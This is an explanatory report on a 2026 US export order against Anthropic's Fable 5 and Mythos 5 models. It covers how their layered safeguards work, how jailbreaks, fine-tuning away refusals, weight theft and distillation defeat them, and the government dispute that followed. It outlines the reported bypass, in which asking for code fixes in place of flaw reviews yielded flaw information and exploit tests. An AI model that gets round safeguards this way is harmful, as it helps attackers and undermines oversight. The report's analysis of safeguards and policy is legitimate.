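# Government demands for AI safeguards that cannot be removed

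## The models, their safeguards and how safeguards fail

Companies that offer powerful AI models add safeguards meant to stop people from using the models for harm, but people regularly find ways past them. Can a government require safeguards that nobody can ever defeat?

The demand for safeguards that cannot be removed became a practical issue on June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models after learning of a way past the safeguards on one of them. How a company could meet such a demand depends on the kind of safeguard. Safeguards include habits trained into the model, separate programs that monitor its traffic, a weaker model that takes over, records that staff can search afterwards, and rules about who gets an account. These fail in different ways, and a company can repair only some of the failures.

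### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with them, the two share the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model does, but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software. Fable 5 went to the public with additional safeguards that detect requests about subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no such handover, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performs practically as well as Mythos 5.

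Without its safeguards, Fable 5 has the hacking ability of Mythos, as Understanding AI pointed out in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. In April, Anthropic had thought an earlier model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release. With Fable 5, it tried to sell the same general ability to everyone while relying entirely on safeguards to hold back the dangerous part.

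Leaving the dangerous capability out of a model would also take it away from defenders. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner never intended. To find one, a person or a model reads the code and works out which unexpected input would break it, and the work is the same whether the finder means to repair the mistake or to break in. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* reports that Mozilla's Firefox team used Mythos Preview to identify 271 vulnerabilities, which the team then fixed. Defenders also have reasons to write exploits, which are programs that make use of a vulnerability. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare tested Mythos on its own live code, where the model could write exploits to check which flaws were really exploitable. Attackers could use the same output to break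 in. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. Many computers go unrepaired for much longer than that, which gives attackers time to use such an exploit.

### One request and the layers it meets

Fable 5 is a hosted model. It runs on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, and users exchange text with it without ever holding the weights. This allows for safeguards before, around and after the model. Suppose someone pastes a few thousand lines of code into Fable 5 and writes, "find the security flaws in this code". This person may have written the code or may be planning to attack a company that runs it. The real case was similar. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the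 bypass behind the order as essentially a request to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

Limits on access apply before a user makes any request. Anthropic provides Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders. By the time of the launch, the programme had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, in more than 15 countries, as Help Net Security reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. OpenAI likewise reserves unrestricted use of its cyber-capable models for vetted researchers and partners. Permissions can also differ by subject. Anthropic planned to give some biologists a version of Fable 5 without the biology safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. Vetting establishes who is asking and with whose permission, which can't be determined from the text of a request. A Glasswing partner could ask Mythos 5 the question about the code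 and get an answer, but the person in the example has an ordinary account and gets Fable 5.

The next safeguard is the model's own training. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and this training changes the weights, so it affects both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. When Anthropic sent Mythos 5 a broad set of harmful requests with no outer safeguards running, about 97% of the responses gave no help with the harm, almost the same rate as for Fable 5. The model might well refuse a blunt request for ransomware. It would not refuse a request to look for flaws in code, nor should it, because programmers ask for this every day and a model that always declined would be a poor tool for writing secure software.

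Fable 5 also has classifiers, separate AI systems that check the exchange. For cybersecurity, they work in two stages. A probe, which is a small detector that needs little computation, screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers that the model computes on its way to an answer). Whatever the probe flags goes to a larger classifier, itself a language model, and the two results are combined to decide whether to block the conversation. The design follows *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a research paper that Anthropic explained for general readers in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Because a false alarm from the probe only leads to a second check, the probe can flag exchanges on weaker evidence. It also reuses computation that the model has already done, which helped reduce the computing overhead to about 1%, from 23.7% for the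 previous system. The larger classifier reads the question and answer together because an answer can look harmless without the question that prompted it.

Anthropic published its categories for cybersecurity requests after the models had returned to service. Fable 5's classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, which help attackers far more than defenders. They should also block "high-risk dual use", such as writing exploits, which security professionals do daily but which looks exactly like an attack. They stop a large fraction of "low-risk dual use", which leans towards defence, and should allow benign work, such as fixing a known flaw.

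Anthropic classes a search for flaws in code as low-risk if other widely available models could find the flaw, and as high-risk if they could not. The user's request can be identical in both cases. The right category depends on what flaws the code contains and how good rival models are at the time, and a classifier has to decide without having tried those models on the code. Anthropic chose to block broadly, including some requests that were probably harmless. Shortly after the launch, Understanding AI found that even the question "What is protein?" made Fable 5 hand a user over to the weaker model.

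When the classifiers block a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice of the switch. Anthropic's comparisons of Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5 suggest that how much help the user loses depends on the task. On CyberGym, a test in which a model has to reproduce a known flaw from a short description, Opus 4.8 succeeded on 78.1% of tasks and Mythos 5 on 83.8%. When the models had to search open-source programs without a description, Opus 4.8 produced at least a crash in 61.5% of targets and Mythos 5 in 80.0%. The gap was much larger when they had to write a working exploit against the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code, with some of the browser's defences removed. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of trials and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. The fallback therefore mainly limits help with turning a flaw into a working attack, and a user who has the code can still get a fairly good search for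 flaws.

The remaining layer is monitoring, which works after the model has answered. Anthropic keeps all traffic with models of this class for 30 days to look for new jailbreaks and for attacks spread across many requests. One person's question about one piece of code would hardly stand out, but the same account asking it about the software of forty hospitals might. Monitoring cannot take back an answer, but the company can use it to decide whether to close an account, and its engineers can learn from it what to repair. Anthropic calls the whole arrangement defence in depth, meaning that each layer is imperfect but an attacker has to get past all of them.

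Since June, Anthropic has also changed what its safeguards block. It narrowed the biology classifier and expects far fewer harmless questions to trigger it. In September 2026, it began to let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code with the successor model, Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The request in the example was therefore borderline in June and an accepted use three months later. A rule that nobody may ever bypass a safeguard has to specify which answers the safeguard should prevent, and choosing those answers is a policy decision.

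### How safeguards fail

The most common way to get past a safeguard is a jailbreak, or bypass, which is a way of prompting a model that its safeguards fail to stop. In its tests, Anthropic also counts attacks that build software around the model or use several models together. The attacker doesn't change the weights or the classifiers, but looks for an input that they handle wrongly. A jailbreak of Fable 5 has to work on the model and its classifiers at once, and to keep working it also has to go unnoticed in the stored traffic.

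Jailbreaks vary widely in how much they unblock. A narrow jailbreak unblocks only one or a few specific behaviours. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. It is more worrying because an attack usually takes many steps, and an attacker with a universal jailbreak doesn't need a new one for each step. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unblock only requests that the company thought were probably harmless and blocked as a precaution.

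Anthropic has used "universal" in two senses. In the report that accompanied the launch, a universal jailbreak was one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks. In its statement on the order three days later, it was one that unblocks a wide range of capabilities. A technique that unblocked a third of the forbidden tasks could meet the second, looser definition but not the first. The difference matters because Anthropic's defense of Fable 5 relied heavily on the fact that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak.

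When the developer of a hosted model learns of a jailbreak, it can fix the problem by training the classifiers on new examples, and every user gets the improved version at once. Preventing future jailbreaks is harder. Anthropic wrote at launch that it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and that it aimed to make them slow and difficult enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

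Training puts the tendency to refuse into a model's weights, and further training can weaken or remove it without any need for a clever prompt. Anyone with a copy of the weights can retrain a model this way, and sometimes so can customers of a service that lets them adapt a hosted model to their own data. The model can keep its skills after the change. Developers also make models without refusals. Anthropic has a "helpful-only" version of Fable 5.1, with no safeguards, and it used a helpful-only Opus 4.7 as the automated attacker in its tests of Fable 5. These versions show that a model's abilities are separable from its refusals, but they don't show how easily an outsider could remove the refusals, because the developer trained them itself. If a retrained model still runs on the developer's computers, the classifiers and monitoring around it can still work.

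The safeguards cannot hold if someone takes the weights and runs them elsewhere. The larger classifier, the fallback to Opus 4.8, the stored traffic and the account checks are all separate from the weights, so whoever runs the copy can leave them out. The refusal training is part of the copy, but the new holder can train it away. The developer cannot repair the copy because it does not control the machine running it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, because its developer publishes them. Someone would have to steal the weights of Fable 5, and the thief would then also have Mythos 5, because the two models have identical weights.

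Distillation is a slower alternative to stealing a model. Competitors collect a large number of the model's answers and train their own model on them. Anthropic reports that it has caught large-scale attempts, and one of Fable 5's classifiers checks for them because the resulting model could have much of the original's ability and none of its safeguards.

The bypass that led to the June order used only prompts. A developer is better placed to notice and repair this kind of failure than any of the others, but a guarantee against it would still not cover a stolen copy of the model.

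### The public bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models and their safeguards for the British government, and was still trying to break Fable 5's safeguards when the model came out. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models for the US government. The National Security Agency collects foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it has an interest in both attack and defence. The National Cyber Director advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates policy across agencies. The Commerce Department also administers export controls on commercial technology, and the government chose to use one on June 12.

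## The US order against Claude Fable 5 and how it was lifted

The order came three days after Fable 5's public release. Anthropic had told the government several times that it would release the model on June 9, and the government did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). In iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report, a person close to Anthropic said that the government had also helped test Fable 5 and had approved its deployment. But sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said that officials had made it clear to Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the executive order on AI that President Trump had signed a week earlier.

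### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

The complaint came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to give out information about software flaws that its safeguards should have withheld. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday, June 11. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios. It is still unclear why Amazon was testing the model. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on it. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

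Accounts of the morning of Friday, June 12 differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and did not explain further. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then had several calls with senior officials and argued that the bypass was narrow. Politico reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him on one call that he was making a bad decision.

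The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. By about 10 p.m. Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone, including Americans. Defense One (2026) reported that some National Security Agency analysts learned they would lose access to Mythos, although the agency may have been able to keep using earlier versions under older arrangements.

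### What the Amazon researchers found

The fullest public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. Anthropic had shown her the report privately and asked for her opinion. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source programs with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems but supplied repairs when asked. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested whether the repairs worked, a process that took several steps and was partly done by hand.

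Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, pointed out that an attacker could use the same repairs to learn where the flaws are. Moussouris did not dispute this, but she argued that the report did not describe a bypass. She said that finding, fixing and testing is what defenders do every day, that the researchers' requests worked because they were defensive, and that removing the ability would make the model worse at repairing software.

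On June 12, Anthropic wrote that the demonstration in the report had identified a small number of minor vulnerabilities, all of them already known. On June 30, it added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The addition matters because exploit code is much closer than a list of flaws to what Fable 5's classifiers are meant to stop. It may contradict Moussouris less than it seems to, because a script that checks whether a repair works has to try to trigger the flaw, and a script that triggers a flaw is the beginning of an exploit.

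To check whether the bypass gave attackers anything new, Anthropic gave the same material to other models. It found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It also named eight models that could all produce the single exploit demonstration, including GPT-5.4, several older Claude models and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. Most of these were on general sale, so an attacker would not have needed Fable 5 to get what the Amazon researchers got.

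That is good evidence that the findings were unremarkable, but weaker evidence about the technique. The flaws in the test were catalogued or planted, and weaker models could find them, so the comparison could not show how Fable 5 would have responded to the same technique when given code whose flaws only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but it described no test on code with harder-to-find flaws and gave no figures for how often each model succeeded. It also had an obvious interest in the result.

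The administration described a far more serious bypass. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Neither claim came with technical detail, and both are hard to reconcile with what Moussouris read. Mythos was set apart by its ability to find several vulnerabilities and chain them into a whole attack without human help, and Kahn noted that the technique Moussouris described did not unlock this ability.

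However, Moussouris was only one reader, and Anthropic had chosen her. She believed she was the only outside expert who had seen the paper, and she acknowledged that the colleagues who joined her in an open letter against the order had not read it. An unnamed source told Axios that the White House regarded her as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of reviewer may have worsened the dispute. That complaint is about her politics and does not bear on her description of the experiment, which agrees in its main points with Anthropic's.

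### Who refused what

David Sacks gave the administration's account on X on Saturday, June 13. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, he said the government had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that it issued the order reluctantly after Amodei declined. Two days later, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, compared this with Anthropic's account, which differs on nearly every important point.

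| Point in dispute | The administration | Anthropic and sources close to it |
|---|---|---|
| What the bypass gave an attacker | The working abilities of a cyber weapon (Rozenshtein, quoting Sacks) | A few minor flaws that other public models also find (Anthropic) |
| What officials asked for | Fix the bypass or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware) | Take both models down within 90 minutes (Axios) |
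| What officials explained | They spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them (Nolan) | No details at first, then only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak (Fox Business; Anthropic) |
| How Anthropic answered | It brushed off the concern, and Amodei refused to act (Fox Business; Tom's Hardware) | It never refused to fix anything (Fox Business) |

Some of this can be reconciled. Anthropic kept Fable 5 running through the afternoon, so it did not do what the 1 p.m. call demanded. It is harder to say whether Anthropic refused to fix the bypass, because it could refuse only if it knew what the problem was. Its complaint about verbal evidence concerned only what the government had supplied. By that evening, the company had read a report that it believed to be the basis of the order, and had apparently already sent it to Moussouris. It knew roughly what Amazon had done and thought it unimportant.

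A source familiar with the government's thinking made much the same criticism, telling Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had paused access or moved to fix the problem instead of dismissing it as isolated. The dispute was therefore mostly about how serious the bypass was and whose judgement of that should count while the model stayed online.

The government has given more than one reason for the order. Sacks attributed it to a refusal to fix a known bypass. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Semafor's unnamed sources said the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. In July, Jeffrey Kessler,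 who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave Congress another reason, according to S&P Global (2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had called the White House, and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

These reasons call for different remedies. Repairing the bypass would be enough if that one bypass was the problem, but it would change very little if the problem was the spread of a model with these abilities.

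### The "is informed" letter

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that Kessler heads, administers the Export Administration Regulations. These rules determine what goods and intangible technology American companies may send abroad. Normally a company can work out from published rules whether it needs a licence. In an "is informed" letter, the bureau instead writes privately to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once, without a draft rule or public comment period.

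Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Public rules often followed those letters. They usually concerned particular customers, while the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world.

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The first is a regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), which lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user". These terms roughly mean a foreign military's intelligence work and the bodies that do it. The regulation applies to certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.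 The second is a statute, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

The letter required a licence to send either model out of the United States, to move it between or within foreign countries, or to release it to a foreign person inside the United States. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic could apply for licences through the bureau's usual online portal, faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, and had to obey until Commerce sent another letter.

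Americans lost access to Fable 5 too because of the rule on releases inside the country. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Anthropic therefore could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses, because a Canadian student in Boston also counted as a foreign person. It needed to check each user's nationality and had no reliable way to do so in real time. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic switched both models off for everybody.

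Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) interprets this as an attempt to comply with the order. A company with such data could obey a similar order without cutting off its American customers, though it would first have to ask all of them for proof of nationality.

The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a control could bar some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

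### Whether the order was lawful

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Anthropic probably does not export anything when someone in Toronto uses Fable 5. Under the rules on deemed exports, Anthropic must have "released" technology or source code. The bureau wrote in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. When someone in Toronto types a question into Fable 5, only text crosses the border, and the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the code.

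The bureau's own past opinions support the same conclusion. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised that using software remotely, without any transfer of technology or source code, is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions are still on the bureau's website and that companies have relied on them widely. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none. But a pending bill is weak evidence of what existing law means, and Commerce would find the bureau's three opinions harder to explain away.

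Commerce could reply that access to a model can amount to having the technology itself because of distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review compares the problem to ordinary software. The rule on deemed exports covers source code, which programmers can read, but not object code, which computers run, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code. If that possibility doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

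The order also fits badly with the regulation on military intelligence because the regulation concerns certain countries and users, while Lutnick used it to restrict users as varied as Canadian programmers and British hospitals. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. The letter also did not identify the controlled goods or software for which Fable 5 would supply necessary information, although the legal definition of "technology" depends on such a link.

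Harvard Law Review raises another possible defence for Anthropic, since the regulations exempt software that has already been widely disseminated. This argument is hard to reconcile with the main one, because if people who use Fable 5 over the internet never receive the model, Anthropic has not disseminated it by letting them use it.

There was also a dispute about procedure. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but no such review preceded the letter to Anthropic. Kessler told Congress that none was required, because "is informed" letters do not need formal approval from the other departments. When pressed on who had assessed the models, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce body that tests AI.

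The best case for the order begins with Fable 5's weights, which Rozenshtein considers the cleanest fit for export law. But a control on the weights would reach only the foreign employees who handle them, since ordinary users never do. Rozenshtein also offers an argument that would cover users. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that helps a foreign user build such a tool might therefore itself be an export. No one can tell in advance which answers will do so, and if Anthropic's safeguards cannot reliably block them, Commerce could defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution.

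On this theory, the order's legality depends partly on how good the safeguards were, which the two sides disputed. Mayer Brown writes that, given the models' reported capabilities, the finding of a risk from foreign military intelligence has a factual basis in the public record. But Lutnick's letter was about the models and did not mention particular answers, and Harvard Law Review doubts that answers no one has yet requested can count as released. Rozenshtein concludes that the legal authority was plausible and the facts were unclear. The legal case for the order was strongest for the weights and weakest for remote use, and the restriction on remote use made Fable 5 unavailable to the public.

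Anthropic chose to negotiate instead of going to court, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, which makes software for litigators, filed a complaint in the federal court in Washington on June 23. Legion is American but employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion said it lost its main development tool overnight and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (the law behind most US sanctions) and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it also sought a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended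 the order during the case.

A week later the government withdrew the order. There is no reported ruling in the case, so it remains unsettled whether remote use of a model is an export. Courts often dismiss a lawsuit once the challenged measure is withdrawn, but Legion could argue that the government has kept the right to reimpose the order.

### Eighteen days of talks

Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington over the weekend after the order and were due to meet officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, named three of the staff: Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team that tests its models for dangerous abilities; Dave Orr, the company's head of safeguards; and Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher.

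It was unclear what would satisfy the officials. Willison quoted an Axios report from that day in which one option was to make sure that no one could jailbreak Anthropic's models, though it said this might be impossible. Otherwise, a source familiar with the administration's thinking said, a change of attitude might be enough, so that "everyone feels safe" instead of dismissed. Two days earlier Sacks had asked for much less, saying that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the bypass. On June 17 WIRED reported the strictest demand, with officials saying that Fable 5 could return only if no one could get around its safeguards. Security experts called that impossible.

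The talks went better once people other than Amodei led them. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei took a hands-off role that helped reduce friction, according to people familiar with the talks cited in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

On Friday, June 26, Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", and allowed Mythos 5 to return to certain trusted partners, which were US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. The letter also exempted the foreign employees of Anthropic and these partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It did not change the restrictions on Fable 5.

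Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, became available again before Fable 5, even though the affair had begun with a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials had approved the users of Mythos 5, so it mattered less whether a classifier could recognise a dangerous request.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on Tuesday, June 30. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter to Brown, in which he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" to export either model, explicitly including deemed exports. Lutnick said on X that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on Wednesday, July 1. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved organisations while Anthropic and the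 government discussed the other members of Project Glasswing.

### The terms of return

The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic worked closely with the government to train to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic said that the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique and does not measure how well the classifier would block methods that no one has reported yet.

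Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier introduced in the repair flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted in June that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defence. She was too pessimistic about whether Anthropic could block the technique, but right that the attempt would make the model less useful to defenders. In July she was still objecting to "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". In September Anthropic opened vulnerability searches to all users, which allowed much of what the June repair had blocked.

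CAISI tested both the safeguards in place before the order and the new ones. According to Anthropic's announcement of June 30, CAISI's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", though this is a company's summary of a favourable result. Amazon's researchers had got past the original safeguards, but a tester can know of a way around a safeguard and still consistently call it very strong. Kessler named CAISI as the home of the government's own risk assessments, so if Anthropic's summary is fair, the government would find it hard to explain why safeguards of that quality justified an emergency order on June 12.

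Anthropic also made four commitments about its future dealings with the government:

- For models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give designated government partners earlier and wider access to the model and its safeguards before release, and will assign technical staff to work with the testers.
- When it finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly, notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It will also pass on its reports about attackers before it publishes them.
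- It will set up teams for joint research on the government's priorities and provide computing power for it.
- It will work towards a voluntary standard for security and testing that all developers of leading models could share.

It also opened a programme for outside researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of such jailbreaks.

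When Anthropic announced that Fable 5 was coming back, it repeated that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and said it expected people to find more of them, including some harmful ones. It promised to look for bypasses, report them and fix them. The government lifted the controls on those terms, which were close to what Sacks had asked for on June 13 but very different from the condition WIRED reported on June 17.

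Lutnick's letter described Anthropic's commitments more briefly than Anthropic did. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments in the letter: to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols and standards for releases, and to inform it of malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. The letter set no criteria for either case, such as how serious another bypass would have to be before the government could take the model offline again, and it gave Anthropic no right to advance notice, a hearing or an appeal.

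## What governments ask for, from absolute guarantees to reasonable care

Officials, Anthropic's staff and reporters described the condition for Fable 5's return very differently, partly because they had different promises in mind. A government could demand any of at least five promises from a developer about its safeguards. The table lists them from strongest to weakest.

| Promise | What the developer undertakes | What would show it broken |
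|---|---|---|
| Absolute guarantee | No way of bypassing the safeguards exists | One working bypass, whoever finds it and however little it unblocks |
| Repair promise | No bypass that the developer knows of stays unfixed | A dated report of a bypass, and a rerun in which it still works after the time allowed |
| Testing promise | Testers looked for a universal jailbreak with a stated effort and found none | Records showing that they did find one, or that they put in less effort than stated |
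| Comparison promise | A bypass gives an attacker no more than tools already available | A harmful task that people can do with the bypassed model but not, or only far more slowly, without it |
| Care promise | The developer took reasonable or state-of-the-art care | Evidence about conduct, such as skipped tests, ignored warnings or safeguards well below those of rivals |

A developer that could truthfully give the absolute guarantee would also keep the repair, testing and comparison promises, because there would be no bypass to repair, find or compare. The other three promises are less strictly ordered. A developer can keep the comparison promise with a model that has no safeguards, if the model's abilities are ordinary, and a careful developer can break the repair promise because it cannot find a fix.

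The absolute guarantee covers every possible input, including those no tester has thought of. It also depends on what counts as a bypass. A company may block some harmless requests as a precaution. If getting an answer to one of these counts as a bypass, a company that blocks more requests makes its guarantee easier to break, even though it has made harm less likely.

A repair promise needs a deadline and a definition of "fixed". If a classifier blocks 99% of tries, about the rate Anthropic reported for its June repair, someone who makes a hundred independent tries has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An official who wanted a complete fix could therefore call the bypass unrepaired, even if the answers that got through were of little use to an attacker. The promise also gives developers a reason not to look for bypasses, since they only have to repair the ones they know about.

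The testing promise describes past tests, so it remains true even if someone finds a universal jailbreak a month later, but it then gives little reason to trust the model. The promise's value depends on how long the testers worked, how skilled they were, what access they had and what they would have counted as a universal jailbreak.

The hard part of the comparison promise is choosing which tools to compare with. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes the rules that twelve developers wrote for themselves. In its threshold for dangerous help with biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI. Developers use these thresholds to decide when a model needs strong safeguards, but they could use the same baselines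 to judge a bypass. Anthropic instead compared Fable 5 with other models on sale in June 2026. This better measures what the bypass added for an attacker that month, but the baseline rises with every release, so each developer could excuse weak safeguards by pointing to the others.

A promise of care covers the developer's conduct, so a successful bypass doesn't break it, though it may be a reason to investigate. Reasonable care lets a company weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. State-of-the-art care requires the best existing methods, so the standard rises as the field improves.

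### Two readings of the US demand

WIRED's June 17 article supports two of these readings. According to its summary, officials wanted guardrails that cannot be circumvented, which is an absolute guarantee. According to its text, Anthropic had to address the alleged vulnerabilities and keep testing, which combines a promise to make repairs with a degree of care. Anthropic could have done everything described in the text and still failed the condition in the summary if someone then posted a new jailbreak.

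The two versions differ so much because "address the vulnerabilities" is ambiguous. It could refer to the behaviour in Amazon's report, which a classifier trained on that behaviour would address, or to the fact that people can trick the model at all, which only an absolute guarantee would address. The request for more testing suggests the narrower meaning, because officials who expected safeguards that nobody could defeat would have had little reason to ask Anthropic to keep looking for ways to defeat them. But the officials may have seen testing as the way to prove the guarantee.

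Other remarks from the administration were inconsistent. David Sacks, the White House adviser, had asked for a patch. But an official quoted in The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* complained that Anthropic had released the model knowing a jailbreak could occur. This complaint is fair only if developers should hold back any model that someone might jailbreak, and Anthropic had said at launch that it could not rule out a jailbreak. The Decoder took the complaint as a sign that the government understood little about AI. It also cited Dario Amodei's 2023 warning that "a jailbreak could be life or death". An official who took that warning literally had some reason to want safeguards without exceptions.

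The order of June 12 required a licence, but no legal text stated the condition for lifting the order. Several officials, some of them angry and most of them unnamed, described the condition in calls, posts and remarks to reporters, and they may never have agreed on a single one.

Anthropic defended itself with a testing promise and a comparison promise, neither of which the officials had asked about. More than 100 security experts and technology executives also made the comparison with other models in their open letter against the order. Both defences failed if the administration was right that the bypass opened up the full cyber abilities of Mythos, but held if Katie Moussouris described Amazon's report correctly. An absolute guarantee was the only promise that the bypass would have broken under both accounts, and Anthropic had never given one.

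### American commitments and state laws

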